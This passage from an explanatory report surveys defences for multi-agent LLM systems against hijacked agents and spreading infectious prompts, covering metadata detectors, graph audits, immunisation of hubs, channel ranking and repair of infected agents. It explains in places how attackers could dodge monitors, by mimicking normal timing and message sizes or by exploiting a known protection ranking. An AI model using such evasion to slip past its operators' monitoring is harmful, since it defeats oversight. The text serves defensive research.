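|---|---|
| Agents' identifiers | 100% |
| Timing | 84% |
| Message size | 68% |
| Order and number of messages | 45% |

These figures are probably higher than they would be in practice because the workflows were simulated, although the message timing and sizes came from a real connection. Removing any one kind of metadata lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points, since the others carried much of the same information. An attacker who imitates an agent's usual timing may therefore still be detectable from message sizes or contacts.

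The classifier was much worse with unfamiliar workflows. When Dangol trained it without one version of a task and tested it on that version, accuracy fell to 18%, close to guessing. For seven of the nine types, it never recognised the missing version. It had learned to recognise particular combinations of agents and couldn't identify the purpose of a new one.

A defender could use such a classifier to notice when an agent's activity stops matching any known workflow. But a legitimate new task might not match one either, and an attack that changes only the text of the messages would still match a known workflow. Dangol's study didn't include hijacked agents, so the 67% doesn't measure how often the classifier would detect a compromised one.

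The same caution applies to methods that identify individual agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites AgentPrint, which identifies the agent behind encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. An operator might be able to tell when an agent's traffic stops resembling its past traffic, but telling whether someone has hijacked an agent is harder than identifying it.

### Removing the text from a detector

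No published test appears to remove the message text from a detector such as G-Safeguard or XG-Guard and measure how well it finds hijacked agents from the links alone. The closest comparison is in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), which covers individual agents rather than groups. Each graph represents one session, and its nodes are the agent's tool calls. Links join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where the output of one appears in the input of the other.

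Zavrak trained graph neural networks to separate normal sessions from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.64 when the networks were given only the tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's input, and it varied so much between training runs that the detector was sometimes close to guessing. The AUROC was 0.92 when they were given vectors made from the text of the inputs and responses instead. Even the first version relied partly on the text, because finding the links between outputs and inputs requires reading them.

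The metadata version reached an AUROC of 0.90 when Zavrak split the sessions at random between training and testing. The same tasks appeared in both sets, so the detector could learn which tools went with which task. The 0.64 comes from a fairer test on tasks the detector had never seen. Dangol's classifier failed similarly on unfamiliar workflows. High accuracy from metadata therefore means little unless researchers also tested on new tasks.

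The links added almost nothing once the detector had the text. A neural network that ignored the links scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the best graph neural network. A simpler method that combined many decision trees and also ignored the links scored 0.975.

Two features of the data make metadata look less useful than it might be elsewhere. First, the attacks changed the tools' inputs and outputs but mostly not the pattern of calls, so they left little trace in the metadata. An attack that made an agent use unfamiliar tools would probably be easier to detect this way. Second, all the attacked sessions ran on one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal sessions ran on eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the text detector may have partly relied on that model's style.

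### What a graph adds for an auditor that can read

A graph may still help someone who can read the messages. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this by having an AI auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol examine records of 100 simulated office workflows. In 44 of them, the agents had made a mistake that the researchers had designed the workflow to provoke. For example, several customer service agents each gave a customer a small credit within their own limits, but the total exceeded the company's cap.

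The auditor worked with one of three versions of the record. The first included a graph annotated with message summaries and details such as who had permission to do what. The second had a bare graph of agents, tools and documents, with the time and channel of each contact. The third had no graph.

| Version | Mistakes found | Average text read, in tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated graph | 44 of 44 | 304,000 | 7.2 minutes |
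| Bare graph | 44 of 44 | 279,000 | 8.0 minutes |
| No graph | 44 of 44 | 357,000 | 10.9 minutes |

With the bare graph, the auditor read 22% less text and took 26% less time than with no graph. The text figure is more reliable, because the researchers ran the versions at different times and the speed of the service may have varied. The auditor ran the same number of commands either way, so the graph probably helped it find the relevant passages sooner.

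The auditor could read the original messages in all three versions, so the experiment doesn't measure what a graph reveals without them. It also couldn't show whether a graph improves detection, because the auditor already found every mistake without one. The agents had broken company rules by accident, and an attacker trying to hide might be much harder to find. Even so, a 22% saving would be worthwhile for an operator with a large backlog of logs.

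For the customer credits, the bare graph would show that several agents had used the payment tool, but not how much they had paid. The auditor would have to read the amounts and add them up to find the mistake.

### When few agents are compromised

Compromised agents may be much rarer than in the earlier scoring example, where they were one in 50. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are compromised, and a detector finds 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 compromised agents and about 100 healthy ones, so its precision is 9/109, or about 8%. For half of the flagged agents to be compromised, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

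A precision of 8% can still be useful. A flagged agent is about 80 times as likely to be compromised as a randomly chosen one, and an operator would have to read the logs of 109 agents instead of 10,000. But automatically shutting down every flagged agent would be reckless. Running the check daily will also produce about 100 new false alarms each day if different healthy agents trigger it each time.

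Combining two signals could greatly improve precision. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, both would flag about 8 compromised agents and 1 healthy one, for a precision of 89%. But their errors are likely to overlap, because a new project can give a healthy agent new contacts, a burst of messages and a higher volume at the same time.

Reading the text doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. About 86% of the sessions in Zavrak's main dataset were attacks. The best graph neural network found 77% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 11%. If only 10 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, then at the same rates, fewer than 1% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

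The 90% detection rate in the example also assumes that most attacks leave traces. Attackers can avoid leaving many of these traces by keeping to an agent's normal contacts, schedule and message lengths. If they did this with 5 of the 10 compromised agents, the detector would find only 4 or 5 in total, and its precision would fall to about 4%.

Staying within normal patterns still limits an attacker. An agent that normally sends D one short summary an hour can't send a large archive without risking detection. Monitoring metadata can therefore slow an attack even when it doesn't identify the compromised agent.

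### The privacy cost of collecting metadata

An operator who collects enough metadata to notice these changes also learns a lot about the people who use the agents. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) found that the websites a research agent visits and the sizes and timing of its traffic can be enough to infer the user's hidden prompt and personal traits. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an attack on encrypted chats with AI assistants. By measuring the length of each piece of text as it arrived, researchers reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

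Anyone who steals or misuses the metadata could make similar inferences, so an operator has reason to record only what a detector needs and to delete it when it's no longer useful. Coarser records would reveal less about users but could hide attacks. For example, daily message counts would have hidden the 12-second gaps between the Moltbook accounts.

Agents can also disguise their traffic by using temporary identifiers, sending messages of equal size and adding dummy messages at a constant rate. In Dangol's tests, this combination reduced task recognition to chance but used 16 times as much bandwidth. It would also hide new contacts and bursts from a defender who watches only the network, but not from an operator who records messages at the agents before they are disguised.

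## Choosing which agents to check, isolate or protect

A defender who can't examine every agent has to decide where to act and what to do there. The possible actions affect spread in different ways and have different costs:

| Action | Effect on spread | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect an agent's messages | Stops some infectious messages before anyone reads them | Time, computation and false alarms |
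| Cut a link | Closes one route | Two agents can no longer work together directly |
| Remove an agent | Closes every route through that agent | The group loses the agent's work |
| Restore an agent to a clean state | Shortens the infection | The agent loses recent memory and can catch the prompt again |
| Make an agent harder to infect | Lowers the chance that an exposure succeeds | A better model costs more, and stricter instructions may make the agent less useful |

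In the epidemic model, an outbreak can sustain itself if the reproduction number, λ times β/δ, is above 1. Inspecting and hardening agents lowers β, restoring them faster raises δ, and cutting links or removing agents lowers λ. If β/δ is 0.6 in the seven-agent example, the reproduction number is 0.6 × 2.34, or about 1.4. Halving β for every agent lowers it to 0.7, while removing any one agent leaves it at 1.2 or higher.

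Hardening every agent also makes it less important to know which ones are central. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that groups running on GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in any topology. With Qwen3-VL, the figure was 37% in a star and about 20% in a chain or a densely linked mesh, while groups running on Llama 70B had their highest rate in the mesh. These tests didn't measure whether agents pass on infectious prompts, but they suggest that topology matters much less when agents are hard to misuse. Even warnings cut cheating by more than half in Vaid's networks.

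An operator can't always harden every agent, because on an open platform other people own most of them. The operator then has to choose where to spend a limited budget.

### Immunising hubs and acquaintances

Network scientists have studied this choice as a vaccination problem. An immune node can't catch an infection or pass it on, so immunising an agent limits spread as much as removing it would, while letting the agent keep working. A defender could approximate immunity by checking everything an agent reads and writes.

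Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated the SIS model on networks of 10,000 to a million nodes, with β/δ at 0.25. Nodes had an average of six links in both kinds of network they compared, but only one kind had large hubs. If the defender picks nodes at random, the share to immunise is:

share = 1 − threshold / (β/δ)

The network without large hubs has a threshold of about 0.16, so the formula gives 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36% of nodes. The simulations gave 38.5%. Hubs lower the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the defender would have to immunise 96% of nodes. In the network with hubs, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, so random immunisation eventually has to cover almost every node.

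Starting with the best-connected nodes worked far better in that network, where immunising about 16% of nodes was enough. In the network without large hubs, it was no better than choosing at random. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran simulations on a map of part of the internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of them cut the infection by less than half, while immunising a much smaller share, chosen from the hubs, prevented lasting outbreaks.

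The advantage of targeting hubs depends partly on how much they send. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* found that targeting hubs helped much less when every infected node was equally infectious, regardless of how many links it had. This resembles the case Niu and colleagues studied, where each agent sends a fixed total number of messages.

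Targeting hubs also requires a map of the network, which a defender may not have. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that needs no map, called acquaintance immunisation. The defender picks a node at random, picks one of its contacts at random, and immunises the contact. Nodes with many links are more likely to be picked as contacts, so the method tends to find hubs without counting links. In a star network, where one central agent is linked to 100 outer agents, a randomly picked agent has a 1 in 101 chance of being the centre, while a randomly picked contact of that agent has a 100 in 101 chance.

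In the seven-agent example, the method picks C and E 21% of the time each, while a random choice would pick each agent 14% of the time. It picks D less than 10% of the time, because D's two contacts each have three links to choose from. The method is therefore good at finding hubs but can overlook a bridge between two groups.

For networks with hubs like the internet's, Cohen and colleagues calculated that acquaintance immunisation can work by immunising about 25% of nodes, while random immunisation needs almost 100%. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar figure of 20–25% and notes that targeting hubs directly is still more efficient. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) says that if links have weights, choosing contacts with heavier links works better. For agents, those weights could be message counts.

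On Moltbook, a defender could pick random agents and protect the agents whose posts they had commented on. This would tend to find widely read agents. An owner of thousands of duplicate accounts could distort the process by having them comment on one another, so the defender would have to merge those accounts first.

### Why the best set may not be the top of a ranking

Removing C from the seven-agent example leaves A and B as a pair and D with a single link to the triangle of E, F and G. If the eigenvector scores of F and G are set to 1, E scores λ − 1 and D scores (λ − 1)/λ. The scores of E's neighbours must add up to λ(λ − 1), which gives λ³ − λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0. The largest solution, about 2.17, is the spectral radius. Removing D instead leaves two triangles, each with a spectral radius of 2.

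| Agents removed | Spectral radius | Threshold for β/δ | Sizes of remaining groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 0.43 | 7 |
| A | 2.23 | 0.45 | 6 |
| C | 2.17 | 0.46 | 4 and 2 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3 and 3 |
| C and D | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3 and 2 |
| C and E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2, 2 and 1 |

D is the best single agent to remove, although C has more links. But the best pair to remove is C and E. A defender who removed the two agents with the highest betweenness would remove D and either C or E, leaving a triangle intact. Ranking by degree gives the best pair but not the best single agent, so the right ranking depends on how many agents the defender can remove.

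Cutting a link can lower the spectral radius as much as removing an agent. Cutting the link between C and D also lowers it to 2.17, and all seven agents can keep working. Removing C would reduce the number of agents at risk, but it wouldn't raise the threshold for β/δ any further.

In large networks, checking every possible set of agents takes too long. There are about 21 trillion ways to choose 5 agents from 1,200, and far more ways to choose 50.

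In 2003, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied a related problem, how to choose the people who should adopt an idea first so that it spreads as far as possible. They showed that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. Their greedy alternative, described in lecture notes from the University of Toronto, adds one person at a time, always choosing whoever most increases the expected spread given those already chosen. If two hubs have the same forty contacts, the second adds almost nothing to the spread once the first is in the set, though both would be near the top if people were ranked individually.

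The greedy set achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread, provided that each person adds less as the set grows. The greedy method would suit a defender choosing which agents should spread a warning, but when a defender removes agents, the gains can grow instead. In the seven-agent example, removing E lowers the spectral radius by 0.17 if C is still there and by 1.17 if C has already been removed. A greedy defender would remove D first and miss the best pair.

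Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. They scored each node by its collective influence:

CI(i) = (k(i) − 1) Σⱼ (k(j) − 1)

Here k is a node's degree, and the sum runs over all nodes j at a chosen distance from i. The method removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. At a distance of one step, C scores 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6, D scores 1 × (2 + 2) = 4 and A scores 3. Once C is removed, E has the highest score, so the method finds the best pair even though its first choice isn't the best single agent.

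On a network of Twitter users, Morone and Makse broke up the largest connected group by removing a set of nodes chosen this way. Removing the same number of top-ranked nodes by degree, PageRank or k-core left 30–70% of the network connected. Many hubs were linked to one another, so removing them was partly redundant. Some nodes with few links mattered because they were surrounded by hubs.

The theory behind the method assumes that a network has few short loops, so the method is less reliable for small, densely linked groups of agents. According to *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks*, breaking up a network corresponds exactly to stopping a spreading idea only if a node adopts the idea once all but one of its neighbours have done so, but an agent may pick up an infectious prompt from just one neighbour.

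### Removing agents from Moltbook

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* tested the effect of removing agents from a graph of comments by 39,924 Moltbook agents. The table shows the size of the largest connected group, as a share of its original size, after removing agents at random, by in-degree (how many agents commented on their posts) or by out-degree (how many agents' posts they commented on).

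| Agents removed | Random | Highest in-degree | Highest out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of the agents at random left almost all the others connected, but removing the 1% that commented most widely, about 400 agents, cut off roughly a quarter of the rest.

These figures measure how agents are connected, not how instructions spread. The test ignored the direction of links, so it counted two authors as connected if the same agent had commented on both authors' threads. An instruction could travel from one author to the other only if the commenter repeated it and the second author read the comment. Most authors never returned to their threads, so removing prolific commenters might reduce spread much less than the table suggests. Widely read authors could still expose thousands of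 agents directly.

### Auditing the most central agents

*MAS-Shield* keeps the network intact and audits the output of the 30% of agents with the highest combined centrality. In the seven-agent example, C and E each score 1.58 and D scores 1.53, so a defender who could audit two agents would choose C and E.

Three small language models check each selected agent's output. If any of them flags it, a panel of larger models votes on it. If the output is wrong, the audit works back through the agents that contributed to it, so it can find an attacker that wasn't on the original list.

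The main tests used six agents, one of them malicious, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This table shows the accuracy of their answers to everyday-knowledge questions:

| Topology | No attack | Attack, no audit | Random agents audited | Central agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.5% | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Ring | 88.9% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
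| Complete | 90.9% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Star | 91.8% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 90.7% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |

Auditing central agents brought accuracy within a percentage point of auditing everyone. But random auditing recovered most of the lost accuracy, and targeting central agents added only three to five points in the chain, star and tree. In the ring and the complete network, every agent has the same centrality, so it couldn't be used to choose which agents to audit.

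The audits in *MAS-Shield* added about 14% to running time when there was no attack, compared with 48% for a method in which agents vote on every answer. Part of this difference comes from using small models for the first check, so it doesn't measure the value of targeting alone. Filtering only CAIR's higher-ranked agents reduced running time by about 27%.

### Ranking channels instead of agents

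*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks channels, the directed links between agents, because some of an agent's messages may affect the outcome much more than others. It combines eight measures. Six come from the graph, such as how many shortest paths use a channel. The other two measure how much accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the channel is removed or its messages are replaced with empty filler. The ranking doesn't require examples of attacks.

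Li and colleagues tested the ranking by inserting false information into one channel at a time in a simulated customer service team. The table shows the share of all successful attacks that entered through the channels each method selected.

| Selection method | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph measures only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

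Random selection did better than 10% and 20% probably because the groups were small and the number of channels was rounded up: one channel out of four is already 25%. Graph measures alone were barely better than random selection, so nearly all of MESA's advantage came from testing how the team used each channel. An analyst with only contact records couldn't run those tests.

Li and colleagues then placed a detector on some of the channels. The detector compared each message with the recipient's other evidence and blocked claims that that evidence didn't support.

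| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring only MESA's highest-ranked channels prevented almost as many attacks as monitoring every channel, with fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks. About two thirds of attacks succeeded even when the detector monitored every channel, so a better detector could help more than a better ranking.

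Targeting works less well when agents share the same information. In the customer service team, one agent knew the company's policy and another had the customer's records, so a false message was hard to check. Software teams and debating agents shared more information and could correct more errors, which left fewer critical channels to protect.

Attackers can also use the ranking. In a test with two protected channels and three attacked ones, always protecting the top two kept the attack success rate to 9% when the attacker knew the ranking but not which channels were protected. The rate rose to 58% when the attacker knew both. Protecting two of the top four, chosen at random before each run, gave rates of 13% and 48% in the same two cases. An operator should therefore keep the exact choice secret and vary it.

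Corrupted messages between internal agents did the most harm, but an attacker would usually have to compromise one of those agents first. When Li and colleagues allowed attacks only through more exposed channels and protected one of those channels, attack success in the star-shaped group fell from 16% to 10%. In most other topologies it hardly changed, because it was already about 5%.

### The cost of a false alarm

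False alarms also do the most damage on important channels. With the same number of channels monitored, accuracy on ordinary tasks was 4.1 percentage points lower with MESA's choice of channels than with a random one. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise suffer a successful attack, MESA's choice would prevent about 0.18 more attacks per 1,000 tasks than a random choice but cause about 41 more mistakes. MESA's choice would therefore be better only if an attack did more than about 225 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may be true of a stolen password but probably not of a wrongly refused refund.

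Removing a hub by mistake can be even worse, because hubs often coordinate the others. Without its centre, a star has no links at all. A defender can weigh this risk by isolating an agent only if:

p × harm from leaving it compromised > (1 − p) × cost of losing it while healthy

Suppose that leaving a compromised outer agent in place would do 10 units of harm, and isolating a healthy one would do 1. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability that the agent is compromised is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the figures for the agent at the centre are 60 and 20, the probability has to be above 25%.

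Inspection has a different cut-off. If inspecting an agent causes a loss of 0.1 units and always allows the defender to prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above about 1% for the outer agent and 0.2% for the centre. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defender might inspect a hub on weaker evidence than an outer agent but require stronger evidence before isolating it.

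False alarms can be common even with a careful audit. In tests without an attack, the small models in *MAS-Shield* wrongly flagged 11–13% of cases. The larger panel reduced this to 2–3%, which is a good reason to run a second check before interrupting a central agent.

### Acting after the infection has spread

Suppose A catches an infectious prompt in the seven-agent example, and every infected agent passes it to all its contacts in each round. B and C catch it in round 1, D in round 2, E in round 3, and F and G in round 4. If a detector flags only A after round 2, removing A would protect no other agent, but cutting the link between D and E would protect E, F and G.

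Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, tested the effect of leaving infected agents, those misled by attackers, in place. They let attackers act for one round and then dealt with either the attackers alone or both the attackers and the infected agents. When the defence ignored the infected agents, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher in a memory attack and 30% higher in a tool attack.

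The detector therefore gives each agent separate scores for being an attacker and for being infected. It uses a graph neural network that reads messages and tracks how each agent's text changes between rounds. It also assumes that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour. If it flags an agent with no suspicious neighbours, it either clears the agent or looks for the source among its neighbours. This assumption could fail if several agents are infected by the same malicious web page.

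INFA-GUARD replaces suspected attackers with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents. The table compares it with G-Safeguard, which cuts off the agents it flags. The figures are attack success rates after three rounds in randomly linked groups of agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
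| False answers, GSM8K | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory attack | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Some of this improvement comes from better detection, and some comes from repairing agents. When Zhou and colleagues removed the defence's components one at a time, removing the repair step made the biggest difference. The defence increased the amount of text the models read by 7% and the amount they wrote by 9%.

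Replacing an attacker with a copy of a healthy agent works well when all the agents answer the same question. In a company where agents do different jobs, a copy of the invoice checker couldn't replace the agent that writes code. The operator would instead need a backup of each agent, and would have to check that the backup didn't contain the malicious prompt.

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to estimate the risk of each agent and link as the conversation develops. It cuts risky links and isolates whole groups of agents that it flags as compromised. With GPT-4o, it reduced toxicity by 58%, and the agents still completed over 90% of their tasks. Isolating a group can stop an infection that has already spread beyond the first agent, but it also cuts off any healthy agents in the group. The 58% reduction comes from detection and link-cutting together,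 so it doesn't show how much better the chosen cuts were than random ones.

INFA-GUARD has to observe at least one round of conversation before it can act, which may be too late if the first message leaks a password. Stopping that kind of attack requires safeguards set up beforehand, such as limiting which agents can read passwords or checking messages before delivery.

Once a defender confirms that an agent is compromised, they can use the contact records to find every agent it has messaged since the likely time of infection. The defender can hold those agents' outgoing messages while inspecting the agents themselves. The defender also has to check any files the compromised agent wrote.
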